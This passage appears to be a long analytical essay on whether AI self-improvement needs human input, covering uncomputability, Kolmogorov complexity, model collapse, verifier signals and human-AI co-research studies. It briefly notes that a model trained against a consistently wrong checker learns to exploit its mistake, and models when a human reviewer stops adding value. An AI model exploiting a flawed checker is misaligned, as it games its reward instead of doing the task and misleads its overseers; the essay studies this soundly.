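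Her effect on growth also depends on how much each of her answers raises AI capability. If each one raises it by 0.1 percent, 365 answers a year raise it by 44 percent, on top of whatever the AI achieves by itself. This makes growth faster, but the growth rate doesn't keep rising. If each answer adds a fixed amount of capability instead, she is like the constant h in h + aI, and the time she can save is limited. Her answers might become more useful as the AI learns to ask better questions, and growth could then accelerate, but the acceleration would come from the AI's improvement.

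If every round of improvement needed one of her answers, the wait would also limit the company to 365 rounds a year, as any other daily human step would.

The AI could get more out of each answer, but this shows how different certainty is from speed. Suppose the company wants to know which of 1,023 programs halt. Asking about them one at a time would take almost three years. Instead, it can ask whether at least 512 of them halt. This is a single halting question, because one program can run all 1,023 together and stop once 512 have finished. Each answer halves the range of possible totals, so ten questions are enough to find exactly how many halt.

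The company can then run all the programs until that number have finished, and it will know that the rest never will. Ten days of human work are enough to settle 1,023 questions. But the last program to finish might take a thousand years, and no general method can calculate the wait in advance.

### A fair coin

An uncomputable contribution can also be useless. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The chance that a particular program correctly predicts the first 100 tosses is about one in 10^30, and it halves with every further toss. Even with infinitely many programs, the probability that any of them matches the whole sequence is zero, so the coin almost certainly produces a sequence that no program can compute.

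Tossing coins won't help anyone build better AI, though. A manager who tosses a coin to choose between two projects picks the better one half the time, and she would do just as well with random-number software, which is computable. A program can't solve the halting problem by tossing coins either. If it had a better than even chance of answering each question correctly, an ordinary program could find the right answers too, which is impossible. It would work through the possible tosses until more than half of them, weighted by their probability, led to the same answer.

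Lucas recognised this difference. He wrote that nobody can outsmart a machine that acts at random, but that its behaviour won't look very intelligent. He also described a machine that chooses by counting decayed radium atoms. A machine can therefore have its own source of uncomputable numbers, so the company doesn't need people to supply them.

The coin's flips and the oracle's answers are both uncomputable, but only the oracle's answers are about anything. At one question a day, she would answer about 3,650 questions in ten years, and some short program contains a list of all the right answers. The philosopher David Boyer similarly objected to Lucas that everything a person ever says is finite, so a machine could reproduce it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas replied that what matters is what a living person could still do. That is a reasonable answer to the question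 of whether minds are machines, but how much AI improves in ten years depends on whether it can find useful answers in that time.

A researcher can speed up progress without doing anything uncomputable. If she chooses the right experiment in an afternoon, and the best available program would need a hundred years to make the same choice, she saves the company a hundred years. An oracle might spend the same afternoon answering a question that no program could answer but that has no bearing on AI. If people could do something no program can, programs couldn't replace them on some questions, but that alone wouldn't make AI improve faster.

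## Whether a self-improving system needs information from outside

People can give an AI information it lacks without doing anything uncomputable. If users complain that a chatbot's answers are too long, its developers learn something they couldn't have calculated. This is "non-algorithmic" in the second sense, meaning that nobody could derive it from what the system already contains. Some writers argue that self-improvement has to stop without such information. One version of the argument is about how much information a program can hold, and another is about what happens when a model trains on its own output.

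### How complex the billionth version can be

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to include the whole record. Changing the programming language changes the figure by at most a constant.

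The programmer Matt Mahoney used this measure in a model of self-improvement. In a mailing list message, *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), he ruled out systems that receive outside information on how to improve and systems in which an outside test selects the improvements. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the resulting model, in which each program writes a successor that has to do better by a fixed measure of success.

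Call the programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and suppose that none of them makes random choices. Anyone who has P₁ and the number n can then reconstruct Pₙ by running P₁, running the program it writes, and continuing until the nth program appears. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity, this gives:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

The constant c is the length of the instructions for repeating the process. Writing a number as large as a billion takes about 30 bits, and marking where the number ends takes about 10 more. A billion rounds of self-improvement therefore add at most about 40 bits plus c, and 40 bits can store five letters of ordinary text. A trillion rounds would add only about a dozen bits more than a billion rounds.

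A machine can build one more complex than itself, though some people on the mailing list assumed otherwise. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample, which appears in McCabe's *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (2008). In it, a machine copies itself but raises a model number by one in each copy. Its descendants are all different, and there are only finitely many programs below any given length, so some descendants must be more complex than the original, even though only the model number has changed.

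Yampolskiy takes Mahoney's bound to mean that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is right if "knowledge" means facts about the world that don't follow from anything the first program contains. The bound doesn't limit ability in the same way.

### What a short program can do

The rules of Go fit on a page. A program hardly more complex than those rules could play perfectly, and beat any person, by following every possible line of play to the end. The only obstacle is time, because Go has about 10^170 legal positions.

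In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go and random moves, and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. People had supplied the rules and the learning method but no examples of good play. Everything it learned about Go already followed from the rules, and the computation made that knowledge usable. Its random choices added bits but no information about Go.

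Yudkowsky made the general objection in the essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagined a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth, and prints out the winner of a final competition. The winner might be very intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than the program's. Random changes to the winner's genes would raise its complexity and probably kill it.

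The essay also answers the argument that an AI must take in information to solve harder problems because a program can't solve the halting problem for all programs much more complex than itself. This is only an upper limit, and real programs are nowhere near it. Yudkowsky would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could determine whether every 50-state machine halts. An AI can therefore improve enormously without raising its limit. He concedes that a closed system could never solve some problems, such as finding the longest time that any 100-state machine can run before it halts, but he doubts that looking at the outside world would help with those either.

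Another objection to self-improvement is that a machine able to build a better machine could already simulate it, so building it gains nothing. Yampolskiy offers a similar proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was then part of a method for solving the problem, so the original program could solve it. The proof works only if "can solve" means solving in any amount of time. As a commenter points out in the forum discussion *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, the new machine may run much faster than the old machine's simulation of it. If the simulation takes a century and the new machine takes an hour, building the new machine is worthwhile.

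The time saved could be large. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) defines a restricted, simplified class of self-improving systems and reports simulations in which running time grew with the logarithm of the number of possibilities to search. If that held generally, searching a trillion possibilities would take only twice as long as searching a million, but nobody has shown that AI research belongs to this class.

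### When complexity does matter

A short program can't contain a long list of unrelated facts. However long it thought, an AI couldn't derive the name of every street in Lagos from the laws of physics. *Complexity and Intelligence* suggests that a few hundred bits might be enough to describe the laws of the whole universe, but that picking out the Earth within it would take far more. Prediction has a similar limit. A commenter in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* notes that a program must itself be highly complex to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

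In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney suggested that such a system might need a model of its environment, of unknown complexity. He also asked whether brute-force computation could make up for missing knowledge.

For AI research, it often could. The code, the data and the random numbers completely determine the result of a training run, so the run adds no outside information in Kolmogorov's sense, even though nobody can predict the result without doing the run or a computation nearly as large. Finding better ways to train on a fixed collection of data is therefore more like learning Go than like learning street names. An AI company also starts with a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing, rather than with a page of rules, and 40 bits on top of that is no reason to expect progress to stop.

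The same is true of finding better algorithms. According to the web essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method requires. The shorter method already followed from the rules of algebra, and AlphaEvolve found it by generating variations on programs, scoring them automatically and keeping the best.

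### How to tell whether a change is an improvement

Some of Yampolskiy's other limits apply to any intelligent system. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter can do. Some problems also leave no room for improvement. Checkers, for instance, has a complete solution, so no future program can improve on perfect play. These limits may be very far away.

Yampolskiy's more immediate worry is testing. Rice's theorem, a relative of Turing's result on the halting problem, implies that no program can always determine whether an arbitrary piece of code has a property such as being very intelligent. He acknowledges that a system avoids this problem if it tests only programs it designed for a purpose. But it still has to choose which abilities to test. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, neither is simply better. The system may also need tests harder than any it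 can currently pass.

Unnoticed faults can also build up from one version to the next. Yampolskiy compares them to mutations and warns that they may eventually affect the system's ability to judge its successors.

He also suggests that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. A complete model of itself would fill all its memory and leave no room to use the model. This objection seems less serious, because designing something better doesn't require a complete model of the designer. Human researchers improve neural networks they don't fully understand, by changing them and measuring what happens.

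Test scores can also mislead. Suppose a company tries 1,000 useless changes and its test has a typical random error of one point. The best of the 1,000 will seem to improve the score by about three points through luck alone. To avoid this error, the company needs to measure the chosen change with a test it didn't use to choose it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines studies that claim recursive self-improvement, records whether each study's headline result comes from the same tasks or signal used to select the changes.

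### What happens when a model trains on its own output

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in a model's training data mentions a certain rare disease. The model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case neither the successor nor any later model in the series will mention it. Common topics last much longer, so the models gradually lose the variety of the original data.

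Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this problem, known as model collapse, famous with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained each version of a small language model on the output of the version before it. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original data in each round of training, quality fell only slightly.

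Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined the same question in 2024 and found that the result depends on whether each round's output replaces the earlier data or joins it. They could calculate the effect exactly for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship to data. If e is the error after the first round, the error after n rounds is:

- n × e if new data replace the old
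- at most e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²) if all the data stay

After 100 rounds, the error has grown 100-fold in the first case. In the second, it never exceeds about 1.64 times the original. Keeping old data limits the error because each new batch is a smaller share of the total than the last, so its errors count for less. Experiments with language models and image models showed the same pattern. Keeping the old data stops the models from getting much worse, but it doesn't give them any information about the world that the original data left out.

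### Zenil's theorem and its assumptions

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that model collapse rules out a singularity through fully autonomous self-training. His main equation describes the data for each new model:

training data = α × outside signal + (1 − α) × output of the present model

Here α is the share of the training signal that doesn't depend on the model's own beliefs. If α stays at 0.1 and the model learns perfectly, the gap between the model and the true data shrinks by a tenth each round, and 90 percent of it is gone after 22 rounds. If α falls towards zero and the model learns from limited samples, nothing pulls it back towards the true data. Rare cases disappear, and the model's average output drifts at random. With no outside signal at all, the typical drift after 100 rounds is 10 times as large as after one round.

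The theorem assumes that the model learns by imitating its training data, that it learns from a limited sample, and that the outside share shrinks to nothing. Zenil states that the theorem doesn't cover systems with a lasting outside signal. He counts results from simulators, real environments and independent checkers as outside signals, so the theorem doesn't cover AlphaGo Zero. No person helped it to play, but the rules of Go provided an outside signal by determining who won each game.

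Current training doesn't meet these assumptions either. Companies keep large collections of human writing and train models on answers that a program has checked. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* therefore calls the result "a theorem about a system nobody is building". This criticism is correct about the main methods at AI companies, but it goes slightly too far, because some experimental systems use their own judgement to decide which changes to keep. Zenil is also right that adding a second AI as a judge may not help if the judge learns from the same outputs.

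The theorem covers less than it seems to, even within its own subject. Zenil treats keeping real data as a way of holding α above some minimum. But in Gerstgrasser's calculation, the error stays bounded even though real data make up only 1 percent of the total after 100 rounds and their share keeps falling. Zenil's equation doesn't describe that situation, because all its artificial data come from the latest model.

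His argument about the singularity also depends on what "autonomous" means. He reasons that α must approach zero because people who predict a singularity expect AI to need less and less outside help. But an AI that needed no help from people could still learn from the world, for example by running its own chemistry laboratory, and α would then stay well above zero.

### How a checker adds information

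A model can learn from its own output if something outside it separates good output from bad. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20 percent of the time. A checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. The model wrote all of its new training data, but every answer in that data is correct, compared with one in five before the check.

Zenil gives a way to measure how far this kind of selection shifts the training data. In this example, the shift is log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits per answer. The measure doesn't capture how useful the change is, but it is evidence that the improvement came partly from the checker. Zenil argues that the choice of training data is part of the learning system and that we shouldn't credit its effects to the model alone. The same applies when people choose the data.

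In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, AI companies check a model's answers automatically and train it to be more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct ones. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much recent progress in coding and mathematics to this method. He warns that progress on such tasks doesn't show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

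The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes every self-improving system as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement, and concludes that the quality of the signal sets the limit on improvement. This is a useful rule, but a poor signal can sometimes be good enough. If a checker is right only 60 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 101 checks is right about 98 percent of the time. But if the checker always makes the same mistake, more votes won't help, and a model that trains against it will learn to exploit the mistake.

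AI judges have this second problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of trying to improve an AI judge's instructions. In four of the rounds, changing what the judge should look for brought no progress. The only gain came from fixing the order in which it wrote its output. The paper recommends keeping AI judges, since nothing else can assess the meaning of so much text, but letting a fixed mechanical check overrule them. It tested only one system on one benchmark, so better judges may do better.

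### What different signals can establish

| Signal | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a proof follows from its axioms | Whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted | A precise statement of the problem |
| Program tests | Whether a program works in the cases tried | Whether it works in other cases | A description of what the program should do |
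| Physical experiment | How part of the world behaves | Whether the result is useful | Equipment and labour, unless machines can do the work |
| Expert labels and tasks | What experts accept as a good answer | Cases where the experts are wrong | Their knowledge, in a form that a system can reuse |
| Users | What people want and how they use a product | Whether their beliefs are true | Their own needs and reactions |

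*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) finds that more than two thirds of the self-improving systems it surveyed use a fixed target that a machine can check. Across 22 fields, whether anyone had built such a system depended on whether a machine could check the results, not on how good AI already was. In five of the fields, AI was already competent but had no such target. If that pattern holds, people may speed up progress in these fields more by finding ways to test the work than by doing the work better.

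Expert-built tasks are one way to supply information from outside. *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital with two people from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes building training environments as "the new data labeling". An environment contains a task, the software that lets a model attempt it, and a rule for scoring the attempt. Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in such environments, but the reasoning is sound. An expert who labels one answer gives the model one piece of feedback, but if she writes a reliable scoring rule, it can score a million attempts without taking any more of her time.

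Sometimes the outside signal requires little human work. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a system in which AI continually improves a collection of software. People spent 30 to 60 minutes a week on it, mainly finding out what users needed, watching competitors and turning what they learned into requests. That figure applies only after people have written a thorough description of what the software should do, and the paper predicts that human work will become a bottleneck if the AI works much faster.

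Experiments and simulations can also supply data without human labels. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that models could overcome a shortage of high-quality training data by generating their own as they interact with simulations and the real world. A simulation contains only what its designers or its data put into it, so models can learn skills from it, but a person or a machine has to measure the real world to correct the simulation's errors.

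### Which goals need people

An AI needs no further input from people if it only has to find proofs in a given formal system, or make a program faster while keeping its output the same. A reduction in training time is nearly as easy to check. *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an automated search that ran about 700 experiments on a small language-model project called nanochat. It found about 20 changes that transferred, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. People had chosen GPT-2's quality as the target, but they didn't have to judge each experiment.

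For facts about nature, an AI needs people only as long as they have to operate the equipment.

Other goals depend on human preferences. Whether an explanation is clear to a 12-year-old, or whether a city's residents would prefer quieter streets or faster journeys, is a fact about people. The same is true of Yampolskiy's choice between better chess and better poker, if the system is meant to be useful to someone. An AI can learn to predict these preferences from past examples, and may do so well enough for a long time. But its predictions become less reliable as the AI produces things nobody has judged before, or as people change their minds, and then only people can show whether the predictions are still right.

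The amount of information can be tiny. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick one design out of 1,000, and a million answers would fit in an eighth of a megabyte. The answers needn't come from AI researchers, since a product's users are the ones who know whether it suits them.

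## The case that people and AI together improve AI fastest

Users can tell an AI company what they want, while its researchers contribute research judgement, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and telling good results from bad. People in the field often call this "taste". It is "non-algorithmic" in the third sense, because nobody has written it down as a procedure.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a machine could learn one part of research judgement, predicting which of two ideas will work better. They collected pairs of competing methods and their results from conference papers. At first, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did about as well as chance. The researchers then trained it on 6,000 pairs, telling it only which idea had won, and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. On 1,585 new pairs, it was right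 77 percent of the time.

When the researchers trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored only 48 percent. They suspect the reasoning was poor because it came from a model that couldn't yet do the task. The model still learned from examples to judge ideas, without a written method. An unwritten skill therefore keeps people in AI research only while they are better at it than the machines.

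### The co-improvement argument

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that people are better than AI at research for now, and that AI developers should build on this. Developers could pursue superintelligence by trying to remove people from the loop as soon as they can, or by building AI that is good at doing research with people. Weston and Foerster call the second route co-improvement and claim that it is faster.

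The argument begins with the observation that AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself without help, and that people and AI are good at different things. Past breakthroughs often combined new data with a new method, as when AlexNet, a neural network, learned from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. Researchers put a lot of effort into finding these combinations and went down many dead ends. Anything that makes researchers better at research should therefore bring the next breakthrough sooner.

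Finally, they argue that developers should work on making AI better at research collaboration. AI has become much better at programming because developers aimed for that, so it should also become better at collaboration if developers build tests and training data for it. The skills they have in mind include choosing problems with a person, planning experiments together and working out why something failed.

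Weston and Foerster also claim that co-improvement is safer, because people can steer the research at every step. That claim could be right even if co-improvement were slower.

The claim about speed needs four premises:

- People are still better than AI at some parts of research.
- People and AI together achieve more than either would alone.
- People's advantage lasts long enough to matter.
- Developers couldn't make faster progress by putting the same effort into autonomous AI.

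There is good evidence that people were still better at some parts of research in 2026. Working together beats working alone only under some arrangements. The last two premises are predictions that Weston and Foerster don't test, since their position paper reports no experiments.

### What people still do better

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions from two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives have changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded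 the results as they would grade any conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' engineering was adequate. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing setup and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Their first hypotheses even resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

The agents made poor decisions about what to do next. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

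Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, a second run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

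AI does far better when it can measure its own success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, this time to correct ten faults in small language models, such as agreeing with users who were wrong and making claims that a source didn't support. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

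For seven of the faults, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods, and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favored the AI, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't improve their methods because they never saw the scores. The winning AI method was the best of about 150, and the scores were noisy, so its top score was partly luck. But AI can make that many attempts cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

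People had also done an essential part of the work beforehand by choosing the faults and the tests that measured them. The two studies used the same model but got opposite results. The most likely reason is that Chen's agents had a score to improve, while Kirgis's had to decide what counted as a good answer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also supports this case. It covers the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents in the first seven months of the year. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. However, an intervention doesn't prove that the person knew better, because they may only have been clarifying a vague request.

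In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ideas alone. They gave six models the research literature through 2025 in four areas of AI, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. On a score for shared ideas, the proposals matched the human papers only 18 percent as well as the human papers matched one another. The models often chose the same problems as people, but rarely the same way of solving them.

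To check whether the unusual ideas were good, Zhong and colleagues also asked 11 reviewers to grade 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. The proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest for expected success, so they don't seem to be good ideas that people had overlooked.

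The comparison probably overstates people's research judgement, because researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked. Zhong and colleagues also tested none of the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Reviewers rated proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, above the human papers for soundness and contribution, though they saw only 16 of its proposals. The study is good evidence that many current models have worse research judgement than people, but it doesn't establish how far behind the best ones are.

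### Whether teams beat AI alone

A team of people and AI may do worse than the AI alone, even if the people are better at part of the job. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

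The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better to begin with. The team beat both by an average of 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, an AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the two as a team 69 percent. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the team 90 percent. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's mistakes per 100 birds, and overruled it at least four times per 100 reviews when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

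Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, and found almost the same pattern in 420 papers. Teams of people and AI did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. AI agents did most of the finding and reading of papers, and the human checks were small. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included an AI working alone, so the 0.35 figure is less certain than the 0.53 figure.

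Teams did better when people and AI took different parts of a task, though the division of work may not be the cause, since those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The finding is relevant to AI research because the work there is usually divided, with people choosing the direction and AI writing the code. In more than 95 percent of the arrangements in the 2024 analysis, a person instead made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

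The averages also leave out the case that favours people most, where AI cannot do the task alone. They compare people and AI together with the better of the two working alone, so they cover only tasks that each can do alone. If AI research would stop within weeks without people, as Cotra believed in April 2026, then people and AI together are faster than AI alone, however badly they cooperate.

In chess, the value of combining people with computers changed within a few years. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played a match in 1998 in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Some of their opponents were grandmasters with computers. Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their skill in directing their machines. Working well with a computer mattered more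 than being good at chess, but only until the programs became so strong that overruling them was nearly always a mistake.

Software development has better experimental evidence, though on a different question. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. People's impressions of how well they work with AI are therefore poor evidence.

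METR (2026) then ran a second trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. Ten of the original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both results are statistically compatible with no effect. They probably understate the benefit, because between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models bring "material acceleration", but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

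In both trials, METR compared tasks developers did with AI to tasks they did without it. METR never had the AI do such tasks alone, so the results can't show whether the developers improved the AI's performance.

### When a reviewer stops helping

The same person can help a weak AI and hold back a strong one. Suppose an AI repeatedly chooses between two options, such as keeping or discarding a change to a model. A reviewer checks every choice. She corrects half of the AI's errors but also overturns a tenth of its correct choices. The table shows the results for 1,000 choices.

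| AI alone | Errors she corrects | Correct choices she overturns | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 150 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 78 percent |
| 80 percent | 100 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 82 percent |
| 90 percent | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 86 percent |
| 95 percent | 25 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 88 percent |

If the AI is right a fraction p of the time, the team is right this often:

0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p

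This equals p when p is 5/6, or about 83 percent. The reviewer helps until p reaches that point. Beyond it, the AI would do better without her, even though her skill hasn't changed, because she has fewer errors to catch and more correct choices to spoil.

A company could easily miss the change, because the team's score still rises from 78 to 88 percent as the AI improves. It would have to test the AI alone to discover that the reviewer now makes the results worse.

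The threshold depends on the reviewer. If she catches a fraction c of the AI's errors and overturns a fraction w of its correct choices, she helps as long as the AI's accuracy p is below c/(c + w). If she still catches half the errors but overturns only 2 percent of correct choices, she helps until the AI is right 96 percent of the time.

The value of the original reviewer also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Accepting a bad change to the training code might waste a month, while rejecting a good one might lose only a few days. If accepting a bad choice does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the original reviewer is worth having until the AI is right about 98 percent of the time.

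She could also check fewer choices. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time overall but can pick out the fifth of its choices it is least sure about, where it is right only 60 percent of the time. It is then right 97.5 percent of the time on the rest. If she reviews only the doubtful fifth, she raises its accuracy there from 60 to 74 percent, and the team scores 92.8 percent, compared with 86 percent if she reviews everything. How people and AI share the work can therefore matter as much as how good either is, as it did for the amateurs in the chess tournament.

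Her catch rate may fall as AI improves, however, because the errors that remain may be the hardest to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this risk in research on making AI safe, where many tasks have no clear test of success. People and AI agents could miss the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that the work was sound. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of the errors and still overturns a tenth of the correct choices, she stops helping once the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

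The example leaves out review time, and including it would lower the threshold further. It treats the person only as a checker, but the researchers at OpenAI also decide what the agents should work on. No score for the agents' answers measures how much those decisions contribute.

### How long the advantage could last

Weston and Foerster expect the human advantage to be temporary. They predict that AI will overtake people in more and more areas, and that co-improvement will end in a system that can improve itself. But they expect people to improve too, because AI will help them think and learn. This could prolong the advantage only if AI improves people's judgement faster than its own.

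Results on judging ideas suggest this part of the advantage could disappear quickly, and may already have gone. Wen and colleagues compared their trained model with 25 experts on 45 pairs of ideas about language models. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, slightly worse than chance. The model was right for 29. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the experts' score to just 27.

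Forty-five pairs are too few to measure the gap precisely, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each. A researcher with a week, or with unpublished results from her own lab, might do much better. Choosing between two ideas is also easier to practise than coming up with one. Still, the experts weren't good at deciding which ideas are worth testing, which is a large part of what people mean by taste.

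Other researchers have extended the approach. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models to make the same kind of prediction, so that they could shortlist ideas before anyone runs the experiments. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to propose ideas, using signals such as citations as a measure of quality. It reports that the trained model's ideas have more potential impact than those of the comparison models. But citations partly reflect fashion, so a model trained on them may learn to propose ideas that are popular with researchers rather than ideas that work.

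Some evidence suggests a longer wait. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the models matched few human ideas even when they had more information about the field or wrote up to 17 times as many proposals, so the gap isn't just a matter of too few attempts. The four newer models matched fewer human ideas than the two older ones. But the model that matched the most also got the lowest ratings from reviewers, so this doesn't mean that the models' judgement is getting worse.

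How soon AI learns a particular kind of judgement may depend on how quickly results come in. Thousands of papers record which of two methods scored higher, but there are far fewer records of whether a two-year research programme was a better choice than the alternatives, and each new one takes two years to produce. People may therefore keep their advantage longest in deciding what to work on for years at a time. This is only a guess, and people also get very few chances to learn from such decisions, so they may not be very good at them either.

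A temporary advantage could still matter. In the equation h + aI, which adds the work of people and AI, people saved about 0.8 years by working only until the AI's contribution matched theirs. But that equation leaves out the possibility that people hinder the AI. A company that left every final decision to people after AI had better judgement would be in the same position as the reviewer whose AI is right 90 percent of the time.

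### Collaboration or autonomy

The least supported premise is that developers should put their effort into collaboration instead of autonomy. Weston and Foerster point out that AI improves at whatever skills developers target, but this applies equally to working alone and working with people. OpenAI is targeting autonomy. According to Fortune (2026), it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that can set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. This goal doesn't prove that the autonomous route is faster or that OpenAI will meet its deadline.

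Chen and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment. They started 30 runs with an idea from one of the human researchers and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others. The agents had to try the human idea first but could then change or drop it. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

This is evidence against one simple form of collaboration, in which a person supplies an idea at the beginning and then leaves. Weston and Foerster have in mind a closer collaboration, with people and AI working together from the choice of problem to the analysis of errors. All the agents had also read the same survey of published research, so even the runs without a human idea drew on human work. The task also had a clear score, and AI needs human judgement least on tasks like that. The result might have been different on the questions that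 Kirgis and colleagues used, because the agents there abandoned good directions too early and a person could have sent them back.

The better investment also depends on whether researchers are short of attention or of good projects. Suppose a researcher can supervise four agents at a time. Her company could make the agents better collaborators, so that her advice makes each one's work 50 percent more valuable and she gets as much done as with six of the original agents. Or it could make them more autonomous, so that each needs half as much of her attention and she can supervise eight. More autonomy is better if she has eight good projects for them. If she can think of only five, she gets five agents' worth of work, which is less than the six she would get from better collaborators.

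In this example a person is still in charge on either route, so the choice is less stark than Weston and Foerster suggest. An agent that can work alone for a week is also more useful to the people working with it, if it asks for help when it should.

A company could test this premise by training two copies of the same model with equal money and computing power, one to work with researchers and the other to work alone. It would then give both copies the same open-ended research questions, with and without a human partner, and have experts grade the results without knowing how they were produced. Co-improvement would be the faster route if the copy trained for collaboration, working with a person, made more progress in the same time than the other copy did with or without a partner. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

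## How much AI has sped up AI research with people still in charge

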